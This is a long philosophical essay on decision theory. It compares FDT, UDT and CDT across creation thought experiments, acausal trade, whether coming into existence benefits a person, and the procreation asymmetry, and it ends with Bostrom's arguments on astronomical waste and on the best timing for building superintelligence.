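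The case has the same structure as Katsaris's version of Prometheus, in which people must mutilate themselves. It also avoids most of the objections to Procreation. The creator makes a forecast about the person it may create, while the father made none about his daughter. There is no line of ancestors. The creator also doesn't care which theory a person follows as long as she cuts off her legs, so the test seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

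Heighn accepts that under FDT people should cut off their legs. Omnizoid takes this as a clear sign that FDT answers the wrong question. In omnizoid's view, it may be a good account of what type of agent to want to be, but it is a terrible account of what is wise for a person in a particular situation. Heighn denies that these are different questions, arguing that people can only do something if they have a decision procedure that leads to doing it, and that anyone with such a procedure is the type of agent who does it. Heighn concludes that if it is good to be that type of agent, it is wise to do the thing.

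This claim is broader than FDT requires. It implies that the drugged man in Parfit's example would be wise to burn his manuscripts, which FDT does not imply. Heighn needs only the narrower claim that the two questions have the same answer when the reward depends on a forecast of the decision itself.

They disagreed about that narrower claim in their last two posts. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid argued that people make decisions only after they exist, by which time there is no chance that they won't exist. In *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, Heighn replied that if the creator predicts a person by carrying out her decision procedure, the decision also takes place in the creator's head, before the person exists. If that decision is to keep her legs, the creator doesn't make her.

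Both descriptions can be true, because Heighn is talking about a decision procedure and omnizoid about a person. The creator may have worked through the woman's procedure before she was born, and the result may have led to her creation. But she is the one who has to cut off her legs. If she doesn't, the creator's forecast was wrong and she is a lucky exception.

One commenter thought omnizoid could avoid the argument about fairness by using the case of Parfit's hitchhiker after she has reached town. omnizoid agreed that the same objection could be made there, but pointed out that the hitchhiker, unlike a created person, had an earlier moment when she could try to be rational. This makes omnizoid's example a purer test of FDT, because nobody can confuse advice to cut off one's legs with advice to prepare for a creator's inspection.

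Another commenter asked both sides to explain their disagreement to a foreigner who had never heard the word "rational". Somebody replied that CDT is about which act is most useful in a given situation, while theories like FDT are about something closer to which way of deciding is most useful in general.

This describes the dispute well, but it doesn't settle which question a theory of rational choice should answer. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a later critique, states that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter objected that this let its author win the argument by definition.

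### Existing in more worlds

A reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* raised the most direct objection to Heighn's claim that FDT beats CDT in Procreation*: "you already exist!" The daughter can't be uncertain about whether she was born. She might be uncertain about how many branches of reality contain someone like her, and the reader thought Heighn had to assume she should care about that number. But caring about it is arguably just a preference, and if so, it is unclear what it means for one theory to beat the other.

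Heighn replied that the question "Should I procreate?" is misleading, because the person asking it may not exist. On this view, the shared procedure runs once in the father and runs again in the daughter only if its first output was to have children. If we assume that she exists and always decides as he did, she will have children too and has little left to decide. This reply is right if the match between their decisions is perfect. If the match is only 99% reliable, a few fathers who follow CDT have daughters, and those daughters can choose a childless life worth $1,000,000.

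Suppose there are 100 worlds that are alike until the father decides. If he and his daughter follow FDT, 99 of the worlds contain a miserable daughter, and the daughters' lives are worth $9.9 million in total. If they follow CDT, one world contains a happy daughter, whose life is worth $1 million. Someone who wants the largest sum over all the worlds will prefer the first result. A woman who cares only about how her own life goes in the world where she finds herself will refuse to have children, and she needn't have made a reasoning mistake.

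*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of case in which an agent decides from the point of view of her earlier self. In "all-upside" cases, she does better by deciding this way, even by her own estimate when she has to act. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, she loses, and the gains go to other possible selves that she no longer believes in. The reader who objected to Heighn classed Procreation* as mixed-upside. If that is correct, arguments from all-upside cases give the daughter no reason to have children.

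A commenter on omnizoid's first reply thought that much of the dispute came down to values. On this view, people who defend FDT in cases like MacAskill's bomb reason as though they valued all copies of themselves equally, while people who defend CDT care only about the copy they find themselves to be. Another reader objected that FDT doesn't value anything, since an agent's values come from its utility function. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a follower of FDT cooperates with her twin without caring about the twin at all. But she gains from cooperating, whereas the woman who cuts off her legs does not. The first commenter was talking about cases like the woman's, in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others.

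Wei Dai, who developed UDT, called the comparison a fair point but denied that it made the dispute merely verbal. He wrote that UDT doesn't require an agent to value every copy of herself equally, but her values can't change as she learns which copy she is. Human values do seem to change in this way, and Dai thinks that what to do about it is a large open problem.

People whose values shift can miss out on good bets. Suppose someone offers a woman a bet that pays her $20 if a coin lands heads and costs her $1 if it lands tails. She wants to accept, but if she stops caring about what happens if the coin lands heads as soon as she sees tails, she won't pay, and nobody who knows this will bet with her. Dai argues that telling such a person to follow CDT isn't enough, because if she followed it, she would fix her values in place if she could.

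The daughter in Procreation has no such incentive, because her father has already made his choice. If she now came to care about how many worlds contain someone like her, the only effect on her own life would be that she would have children and be miserable as a result.

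## Bob the Jerk: creating someone who would have created you

The father in Procreation brought his daughter into existence. In June 2012, a LessWrong user posed a problem without even that connection. Omega gives you a machine that can create Bob, a jerk who would make every day of your life somewhat worse. In some other possible worlds, Bob existed and you did not. In those worlds, he would have created you if and only if you would create him.

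Prometheus had at least created the person he wanted money from, whereas Bob has done nothing for you. Under CDT you should not use the machine, because its only effect would be to create Bob. The same is true under EDT if this is the only world, since you already know that you came into existence without Bob's help. A follower of UDT has to calculate whether to use it, because she chooses her policy as if she didn't yet know whether she or Bob had come first.

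### When the bargain pays

Let *Y* be the utility of a day without Bob and *X* the amount he takes away, with never having existed set at zero. Suppose first that you came first in half of the worlds and Bob in the other half. If your policy is to create him, you live with him in every world. If it is to refuse, you live without him in your own worlds and don't exist in his. On average, a day is worth:

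- Create Bob: ½(*Y* − *X*) + ½(*Y* − *X*) = *Y* − *X*
- Refuse: ½*Y* + ½ × 0 = *Y*/2

You should therefore agree only if *Y* is at least 2*X*, so Bob can reduce your utility by up to half and still be worth creating.

Now suppose that there are *n* worlds in which you came first and *m* in which Bob did, all equally probable. The totals are:

- Create Bob: (*n* + *m*) × (*Y* − *X*)
- Refuse: *n* × *Y*

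Creating him is at least as good as not creating him if *m*(*Y* − *X*) ≥ *nX*, or, assuming *X* is less than *Y*, *m*/*n* ≥ *X*/(*Y* − *X*). In other words, the fraction of your utility Bob takes away must not exceed the fraction of worlds in which he came first. If *X* is not less than *Y*, life with Bob is no better than never having existed, so you can't gain by creating him.

The table shows what this requires if a day without Bob is worth 10.

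| Daily loss from Bob | Lowest acceptable *m*/*n* | Bob's worlds needed for every 1,000 of yours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 112 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 9 | 9,000 |

If Bob lowers your daily payoff by 2 and has one world for every thousand of yours, creating him gives a total of 1,001 × 8 = 8,008, compared with 10,000 for refusing. At those odds, he would be worth creating only if he lowered your daily payoff by less than 0.01.

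These calculations also assume that Bob always knows what you would do. If he creates you 90% of the time when you would create him and 10% of the time when you wouldn't, the threshold of 0.25 rises to 0.3125. At 60% and 40%, it rises to 1.25.

A coin toss makes the case for agreeing as strong as it can be. A god has complete plans for two people, you and Bob, and tosses a coin to decide which to create. You win the toss, and the god lets you decide whether to create Bob too. In this version Bob is merely annoying, and he finds you equally annoying. Each of you would have a day worth 10 alone or 8 with the other around. Before the toss, your prospects and Bob's are:

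| | Bob would create you | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| You would create Bob | You 8, Bob 8 | You 4, Bob 9 |
| You would refuse | You 9, Bob 4 | You 5, Bob 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of you does better by refusing, whatever the other would do, yet you would both rather have 8 than 5. But here the coin has landed by the time anyone chooses, so the person choosing can only lose by cooperating, whereas two prisoners who cooperate both benefit. In that respect the problem is a counterfactual mugging in which the benefit is existing.

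### How much a merely possible person should count

Outside the coin-toss version, you have to estimate *m*/*n* without being able to count possible worlds. One common proposal gives more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, halving it for each additional binary digit. Bob would create you in particular, so a complete description of him seems to include a complete description of you, plus whatever else makes him Bob. That would make him less probable than you. If the additional part were only ten digits long, he would have one world for every 1,024 of yours. When he makes you lose 2 out of 10, creating him is worthwhile only if the additional part is at most two digits long, which is too short to describe a person.

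One reader thought this made Bob improbable enough to ignore, though he couldn't prove it. Another was relieved, because otherwise we might have to fill the universe with people who would have created us. Five people as unpleasant as Bob, each reducing the value of your life by 2 a day, would bring it down to zero.

The argument is weaker if Bob also received a machine from Omega, because the machine could store your blueprint so that Bob wouldn't have to. He would still need an unusual attitude to the problem, but his worlds might not be much rarer than yours. It is less convincing to reply that you had to think of Bob to worry about him, so a description of you already includes one of him. A few words can express the idea of a man who would create you, but they leave out nearly everything a world must contain for him to exist. If "Bob" means anyone who roughly fits those words, he exists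 in more worlds, but you then have to know how many of these people would create you rather than somebody else.

The bargain with Bob is a small example of a pre-existence deal, a term from Stuart Armstrong's series of forum posts *Acausal trade* (2017). In acausal trade, two parties with no causal contact each do their part because they predict that the other will. In a pre-existence deal, agents honour an ideal agreement among all the agents that could have existed, ignoring the fact that they themselves happen to exist.

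In *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms*, Armstrong explores how much weight such an agreement might give each member. He imagines "waiting souls" who represent different sets of values and negotiate before the universe begins. If they give everyone equal weight, an agent with almost no chance of existing counts as much as one who is certain to exist, but its weight suddenly drops to nothing when that chance reaches zero. Armstrong therefore prefers to weight each agent's utility by its probability of existing. If Bob exists in one world for every thousand in which you exist, he would get a thousandth of your weight.

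Another objection is that the bargain makes no sense. Bob comes out of your machine, so perhaps he couldn't have existed in a world without you. If people can't have had a different origin, you couldn't have come out of Bob's machine either, and he could only have made someone exactly like you. The bargain can still work if both parties care about people exactly like themselves. A follower of UDT might also say that the bargain needs only two decision procedures, and that each could exist in worlds with different histories.

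### Anti-Bob

If merely possible people can give you reasons to act, some of them will give you reasons not to create Bob. One reader invented an "Anti-Bob", who would create you if and only if you don't create Bob. Suppose he has *k* worlds and is as unpleasant to live with as Bob. Refusing to create Bob then gains you a life in each of those worlds, so creating Bob is the better policy only if (*m* − *k*)/*n* is at least *X*/(*Y* − *X*). With a daily loss of 2 out of 10, that threshold is 0.25. If Bob has 300 worlds and you have 1,000, the ratio is 0.3 and you should create Bob. If there are also 100 worlds with an Anti-Bob, the ratio falls to 0.2 and you should refuse.

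A crueller Anti-Bob would create you and torture you forever if you created Bob. Without any Anti-Bobs, creating Bob in this example is better than refusing by 300 × 8 − 1,000 × 2 = 400. A single world in which each day is worth less than −400 to you would outweigh that advantage. The same reply applies to threats from a possible AI, since one can imagine another AI that threatens to punish you for complying.

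Bob and Anti-Bob needn't cancel out exactly. The reader who invented Anti-Bob thought Anti-Bob was even less probable than Bob, and there is some reason to agree. Bob may gain from his policy, because it gives people like you a reason to create him. Anti-Bob gains nothing by rewarding people who don't create Bob, so we would expect fewer agents like him. But this only helps Bob if he exists in enough worlds. Bob also has an equivalent worry about an "Anti-You" who would create him and torture him if he created you. If that deters him, he won't create you whatever you do, and you gain nothing by creating him.

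### What acausal trade needs from its parties

LessWrong's wiki article *Acausal Trade* describes a bargain that looks much like Bob's. An agent whose goals mainly require time finds itself in a universe with plenty of space, where it can do little for those goals. It creates a second agent, whose goals mainly require space, by running that agent's program. It does this because it expects the second agent, in a universe with plenty of time, to create it in return. Each agent gets more of what it wants than it could have got alone.

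Such a trade can work only if each agent thinks there is some chance that the other exists. Each must also predict the other well enough to know whether it will do its part, and be able to do something the other values enough to act in return. As a commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* pointed out, both must also have thought of trading this way, which our ancestors had not.

The gains from trade fall faster than the probability that the other party exists. Suppose two agents can each raise the other's utility by any amount *x* by giving up *x*²/2 of their own. If both are sure that the other exists, each raises the other's utility by 1, gives up ½ and ends up ½ better off. If each thinks the other exists with probability *q*, it is worth raising the other's utility only by *q*, which means giving up *q*²/2. Each then expects to receive *q* × *q*, for a net gain of *q*²/2. At *q* = 0.1 the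 gain is 0.005, a hundredth of the gain when both are certain. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because the parties are less likely to get anything in return and also offer less.

Prediction looks harder still. To work out whether you would create him, Bob must work out what you would conclude about him, which depends on what he would conclude about you. If each tried to simulate the other, neither would finish. Andrew Critch's 2023 post *acausal normalcy* points out that the two could instead write arguments or formal proofs about each other. One method uses constructions like Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "each of us would create the other", and suppose that each party's rule is to create the other on finding a proof of S. If S is provable, both will find the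 proof and act on it, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and both agree to the bargain. This could work for two computer programs that know each other's code, but no human can prove theorems about how she will decide.

Bob must also know whom to create. In *Acausal trade: being unusual*, Armstrong stresses that causally disconnected agents know little about each other. They may know statistically how often life evolves and what it tends to be like, but if you are unusual, they can't find that out. Unusual agents therefore gain little from acausal trade, and they also have less reason to take part. Armstrong imagines that all humans have the same goals and that one of them, whose way of making decisions happens to be unconnected with everyone else's, gets to decide what humanity will do. Distant agents will have based their behaviour on ordinary humans, so she can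 refuse to trade without changing what they do. Bob, who lives in a world without you, would need to know about you in particular, and he could hardly have thought of you unless someone gave him your blueprint.

Partners who exist somewhere are more promising, and one needs to know about them only in general terms. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a report by Johannes Treutlein, starts from the twin prisoner's dilemma, played by two artificial agents running identical code. Humans may be in a similar position with agents elsewhere in a very large universe. Since those agents may have different goals, everyone could do better if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals. According to the report, EDT, FDT and some variants of CDT all recommend cooperating under the right conditions. This gives humans a reason to consider the preferences of agents who may exist elsewhere,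 but it doesn't give them a reason to repay someone who doesn't exist.

### Insurance against never existing

The problem is hardest when Bob exists nowhere and merely could have existed. A follower of UDT can still count the worlds where Bob exists, but Armstrong doubts that anyone who doesn't already count possibilities she has ruled out could have a reason to start. If Omega tells you there was a 50% chance that someone with radically different values, which seem stupid to you, would have been born in your place, you gain nothing by promoting those values now.

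Armstrong agrees that an agent in a counterfactual mugging shouldn't pay either if she first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. But an agent who thinks about such games in advance does well to bind herself to pay. With Bob, Armstrong writes, "never-existence insurance always arrives too late", because nobody can bind herself before existing, and from your first moment the bargain has only downsides.

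His other models of bargaining show how much depends on when the agents negotiate. Under "existing souls", an agent's utility counts only if that agent exists, so two agents who can't coexist owe each other nothing. This doesn't settle Bob's case, because he can coexist with you if you create him. The model also treats each agent's chance of existing as fixed, whereas you and Bob are bargaining over existence itself. Under an "advantage only" rule, agents join a bargain only if they still stand to gain once they have seen who else is involved. You would stay out, because you already exist and would lose 2 a day if you created Bob.

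Armstrong allows that an agent could benefit from honouring pre-existence deals in some cases, such as when a large network of agents enforces them. Bob can't enforce anything himself. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, distinguishes a copy of yourself in the next room, whom you will meet after you have both chosen, from a copy in another universe, whom you will never meet. The Bob who might have created you is like the copy in another universe. You would meet the Bob who comes out of your machine, but he had no part in deciding whether you would exist.

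Armstrong thinks you would want to make such deals if worlds in which you never existed are real and you care what happens there. The deals would then be ordinary acausal trades with distant parts of reality, and *n* and *m* would be numbers of actual worlds.

The last exception, as in the Prometheus case, is that you might be a simulation Bob is running to decide whether to create you. If you are, choosing to create Bob leads him to create a person whose life is worth *Y* − *X* a day. If you aren't, you lose *X* a day. With *Y* at 10 and *X* at 2, creating Bob is worthwhile if you think there is at least a 20% chance that you are his simulation and you care about that person as much as you care about yourself. But to simulate you, Bob would need to know in detail what you are like, even though nobody like you has ever existed in his world.

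## Whether coming into existence can benefit the one who exists

The calculations about Prometheus, Procreation and Bob all give never having existed a utility of zero and existing a utility of *V*. This puts the two on one scale, like having no money and having some, but someone who never existed isn't there to be badly off in the way a poor person is. Several philosophers have concluded that existing can't be better for a person than never having existed. If they are right, *V* either has no meaning or measures something other than a benefit.

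*Goodness is reducible to betterness* (Broome, 1993) gives the best-known argument that existing can't be better for someone than never having existed. Suppose it is better for a woman to live than never to have lived. Then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her. But she wouldn't have existed, so nothing could have been worse for her. Therefore, living isn't better for her than never having lived. If this argument is sound, the same reasoning shows that even a life of unbroken agony is no worse for the person living it than never having existed.

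Melinda Roberts avoids this by holding that people who don't exist have a well-being level of zero. This would make the zero in the formula literally true, but it is hard to believe. Bykvist (2007) objects that someone who does not exist isn't well off to any degree, even zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The value of existence*, add that Roberts seems to contradict herself, since she also says that a non-existent person has no properties. Like Roberts, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, argue that never existing can be worse for a potential person. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz read them as suggesting that a person is an abstract object, a collection of properties that could exist even if nothing had them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that abstract objects don't have bodies, feel happy or make decisions.

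### Good without being better

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) accepts that never existing would not have been worse for anyone. He argues that being caused to exist can still be good for a person, though not better for her than never existing. He begins with a man who is dying painfully and has already said his goodbyes. The man may decide that lingering on would be worse than nothing. He only has to consider what lies ahead of him, without comparing it to what being dead would be like. Parfit thinks we can judge whole lives in the same way.

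Parfit argues that if it benefited him to have his life saved just after it started, he needn't deny that it benefited him to have it started. One objection is that we benefit someone only if we make her better off than she would otherwise have been at that time. Parfit replies that if being dead is not a state in which one can be worse off, saving a life fails this test too. Yet saving a drowning child surely benefits the child, and if we can make an exception for saving a life, we can make one for starting a life.

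The opponent can fall back on a weaker rule, that we benefit someone only if we do what is better for her. Rescuing the child satisfies this rule, because drowning would have been worse for the child, but creating a person does not. Parfit admits this, but answers that creation is plainly a special case, and that appealing to a general rule just assumes that the rule has no exceptions. His answer shows that his view is defensible, which is all he claims, but it doesn't give an opponent much reason to adopt it.

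On Parfit's view, being created can still benefit some people more than others. If Jack's life is barely worth living and Jill's is well worth living, being created was good for both but much better for Jill. Parfit (2017) later called such goods "existential benefits". A purely self-interested woman in front of Prometheus's boxes could therefore assign *V* to the benefit of having been created and zero to its absence. But she would have to admit that nobody would have been worse off if Prometheus had filed her blueprint away.

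### The full comparison

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Parfit conceded too much. In their view, "better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs, and it can hold only if all three exist. A state of affairs can exist as an abstract possibility even if it never comes about, but a person exists only if she is alive. A living woman can therefore truly say that existing is better for her than never having existed. If she had never existed, the relation would have lacked one of its terms, so never existing would not have been worse for her.

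Broome assumes that if one outcome is better for someone than another, it would still have been better for them if the other had come about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept this when the person exists in both outcomes, and they suggest that we overgeneralise from such cases. They also point out that nobody assumes the same about preferences. A woman can prefer a world that contains her to one that doesn't, even though she would have had no preferences in the second world.

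This seems to defeat Broome's argument, but it only makes the comparison possible. Something must still make existing better for her, and it can't be a higher level of well-being, since she would have no level if she didn't exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz propose asking what her guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer that she not exist rather than live in misery, and that she live happily rather than not exist. The first preference is easy to accept, but the second is more doubtful, because if she didn't exist, the angel would have nobody to feel sorry for. They also concede that it may be impossible to explain "for her sake" without relying on what is better for her.

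Some people think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. This principle is a problem for them if they also deny that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a choice between two future populations of the same size, made up of different people. One group would have excellent lives and the other hellish ones, and the choice makes no difference to anyone already alive. If the denial is right, the first future is not better for anyone, so by the principle it isn't better at all. Broome and Parfit avoid this result because they don't accept the principle.

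Accepting the comparison also raises a problem, because with a few further assumptions it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge this and suggest that one might doubt the further assumptions instead of the comparison.

### What the agent wants

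Decision theory doesn't need to settle whether existence can benefit someone, because utility here measures how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, and people can prefer outcomes that do them no good. A woman who has been unhappy all her life may still be glad that she existed, because she raised two children who are doing well. A contented man may not care whether he ever existed. *V* is positive for her and zero for him, although he has had the better life.

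For the same reason, we can't use these preferences to determine who has benefited from existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention the simple proposal that one history is better for a person than another if she prefers it, which would let her compare a history that includes her with one that doesn't. They reject the proposal as it stands, and the case of the unhappy mother illustrates one reason why.

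If *V* is a preference, the zero needs no special explanation either. Let *N* be the utility she gives to never having existed. With a Prometheus who is right 90% of the time, leaving Box A behind is better than taking both boxes by 0.8 × (*V* − *N*) + $70. Only the gap between *V* and *N* matters, so we can set *N* at zero without changing the result. She does need a definite preference between the two histories and some idea of how strong it is. Nobody could offer her a real bet with never having existed as the losing outcome, so her estimate of *V* will be less reliable than the traveller's estimate of what her life is worth.

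If existing can't be better for anyone, the case of Parfit's hitchhiker is unaffected, because she exists throughout and stands to lose the rest of her life. The policy calculations for Prometheus, Procreation, Bob and the creator who wants people to cut off their legs also still hold, provided the agent prefers a world that contains her. They fail for an agent who cares only about her own well-being, because she has no ground for ranking her existence above or below never having existed, and so has no *V* to put in the formula.

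If coming into existence cannot benefit the one who exists, that is a bigger problem for people who think a created person owes her creator something than for followers of UDT, who never relied on such debts. The bargain in which natural selection, or "Azathoth", creates people in exchange for descendants seems fair only if being created benefited those people. The same is true of the imaginary debt to one's ancestors that Katsaris mocked.

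### Never having existed and ceasing to exist

Death differs from never having existed because it happens to someone who has something to lose, though people who fear death may assume the two are equally bad. Broome (2005) explains the harm of death by comparing two possible lives of the same person. If a woman dies at 40 and would otherwise have had another 40 good years, her life as a whole is less good than it would have been, and her death harms her by that difference. If she had never been born, there would have been no shorter life to compare with the longer one. The driver in the desert therefore offers the traveller a benefit disputed only by followers of Epicurus, who thought that death does no harm.

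Parfit instead groups starting to exist with ceasing to exist, because both happen to actual people, and separates them from never existing, which happens to nobody. So a person can be glad she was born and call it good luck, but it would not have been bad luck for her, or a loss, if she had never existed.

The philosopher Bernard Williams offered another way to explain why people have reason to go on living. He thought some wants are conditional on being alive. Someone may want to be healthy if she lives, but this gives her no reason to live. Other wants are "categorical" and do give her a reason. *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton 1994), a pair of papers, discusses this idea. Broome speculates there that the only goods that give us reason to stay alive may be those of continuing what we have started, such as a career or bringing up children. Since nobody has started anything before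 she exists, on this view a woman can have reason to avoid death but no reason to mind the thought of never having been born.

Many people in front of Prometheus's boxes might describe themselves in this way. They don't care whether they ever existed, but since they do exist, they would rather have $200 than $100. Broome shows that this attitude is harder to hold consistently than it seems. If existing with $100 and existing with $200 are each exactly as good as never having existed, they must be exactly as good as each other, and then the extra $100 is worth nothing. A consistent agent has to say which sum would make existing exactly as good as never having existed, and her best policy depends on her answer:

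| Never having existed is as good as | Leave Box A | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing with no money | $90 | $20 |
| Existing with $100 | $0 | $10 |
| Existing with $200 | −$90 | $0 |

The figures in the top row come from HonoreDB's calculation for people who wouldn't mind never having existed. The other rows show that a $100 difference in what "wouldn't mind" means is enough to reverse the advice.

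Morton finds a consistent way to keep the attitude. Never having existed may be incomparable with existing, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Existing with $200 can still be better than existing with $100. But an agent who thinks this can't assign a utility to never having existed, so UDT can't rank two policies that give her different chances of existing. She can only compare the sums she could collect if she exists, and that comparison favours taking both boxes.

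### Reasons to create other people

Some of the creation cases also involve creating somebody else. If the woman in front of the boxes may be Prometheus's simulation, she has to decide whether the happiness of a person he might create is worth giving up $100. Many people would say that this happiness gives her no reason to give up the money. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, sets out the two beliefs behind this answer: there is a strong moral reason not to create a person who would be miserable, but a person's future happiness is no moral reason to create her. Earl means moral reasons that can make an act a duty, so creating happy people might still be admirable.

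The two beliefs are hard to hold together. If only people who actually exist at some time matter morally, then the misery of someone we decide not to create seems to give us no reason against creating her. If merely possible people matter too, then both their happiness and their misery seem to count. Giving up the belief about happy people would resolve the conflict, but Earl points out that most of us would then have often failed to consider a moral reason for having a child. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) is willing to give it up, arguing that it loses its appeal on reflection.

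Parfit suggested an explanation that relies on existence being good or bad for people. If a couple have a wretched child, they do something bad for him, but if they don't have a happy child, this is bad for nobody. He thought this the best explanation available but rejected the principle behind it, which condemns an act only if it is bad or worse for someone who lives at some time. If we use up the world's resources, and this also changes who is born later, those people may have lives worth living and owe their existence to our choice. They would then have no complaint, but Parfit thought we would still have done something wrong.

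Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, blames the difficulty on the assumption that well-being is something to promote. He proposes instead that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and he compares having children to making promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to keep them. Similarly, we should ensure that if a person exists, her life goes well. Creating a miserable person violates this requirement, while creating a happy person and creating nobody both satisfy it.

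Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, object that this explanation relies on a further asymmetry, which Frick leaves unexplained and which in effect restates the original one. Under the requirement, a miserable life counts as a failure, but a happy life counts as no more of a success than no life. Someone who doubted the asymmetry would want to know why. The comparison with promises may not help. Aaron (2022) argues that it fails. One obvious difference is that many people think a happy life is worth having for its own sake, while few think this of a kept promise.

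A related view applies the asymmetry to what is good for the person herself. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing, even though a happy life is not better. If this view is correct, a self-interested agent could have a negative *V* but never a positive one. Nebel relies on the idea of conditional goods, which are good for a person if she exists but give no reason for her to exist. Broome also considered this idea. He thought an inconsistency like the one over the two sums of money might be tolerable in practice, but he abandoned the idea because it can also rank options in a circle. Suppose a couple's only child will have a well-being of 5 if they stop at one. If they have a second, the two children will have either 6 and 1 or 4 and 4. If a child's well-being counts only if she exists, then 6 and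 1 is better than stopping at one child, 4 and 4 is better than 6 and 1, and stopping at one child is better than 4 and 4. The ranking can't guide the parents, because whichever option they choose, another is better.

The asymmetry makes the simulation argument for taking one box much weaker. If the new person's happiness is no reason to create her, and the simulated woman has no other wish for her to exist, only the loss of the $100 matters. At even odds of being the simulation, leaving Box A is then worse by $50 in expectation. The asymmetry also undermines the suggestion that Prometheus's one-boxers do better because there are more of them, since it implies that the extra happy people are not a reason to prefer their policy.

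The policy calculation for a real woman depends on how much she wants to have existed. In the version where Prometheus creates only people he expects to mutilate themselves, mutilation was the better policy for a woman who valued existing at $5 million, although the injury cost her $4 million and refusing paid $1 million. Now suppose that existing, unharmed and without the money, is worth exactly as much to her as never having existed, so that *V* is zero:

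- Bear the cost: 0.9 × ($0 − $4,000,000) = −$3,600,000
- Refuse: 0.1 × ($0 + $1,000,000) = $100,000

Under UDT she should now refuse, as she should under CDT and EDT. Even with a positive *V*, she should refuse under UDT if she values having existed at less than $4,625,000.

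## Superintelligence as a benefit that outweighs every present cost

Unlike the woman in front of Prometheus's boxes, who can't affect whether she was born, people alive today may be able to affect how long they live. Some researchers think that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, could cure ageing and disease and later allow enormous numbers of new people to exist. If money or work given now makes these benefits more likely or brings them sooner, it helps cause them, and CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all count benefits that an action helps cause. The dispute is about how large the benefits are and how much people may risk to get them.

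### Astronomical waste

The best-known estimate of the potential lives lost through delay is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For a more cautious estimate, Bostrom supposes that each star supports only 10¹⁰ biological humans, which gives a loss of more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives a second.

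Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed the top priority. He reasons that an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects, would lose all of those lives and not just the first few. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause or prevent would last for years or decades. If the resources will be usable for a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of their value, so reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

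This argument counts the happiness of possible people as a reason to create them, which anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry will deny. Bostrom therefore also considered a view on which extinction is bad only for people who live at some time. If nobody alive in 2003 could expect to benefit from settling space, each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life on average through extinction. Bostrom considered this a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it unwise to assume less than a 1% chance that some of them would live to enjoy the benefits. On this view speed matters too, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives gain nothing from it.

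### Living long enough to benefit

Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,000. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills her immediately. Launching it increases her expected years of life if (1 − *x*) × 1,000 is more than 40, or whenever *x* is below 96%.

Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that level, life expectancy would be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years, and the highest acceptable risk from building superintelligence would be 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient who will die of heart disease without dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe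 either.

Most estimates of the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone are far below 96%, though Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly would. Irving (2026) puts the risk at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.

If the risk is below the threshold, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting while researchers make the technology safer might be better still. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate *r*. Expected years of life are highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), or immediately if it is already lower. The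 table applies this formula to life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme. If it improves very quickly, a few years are enough.

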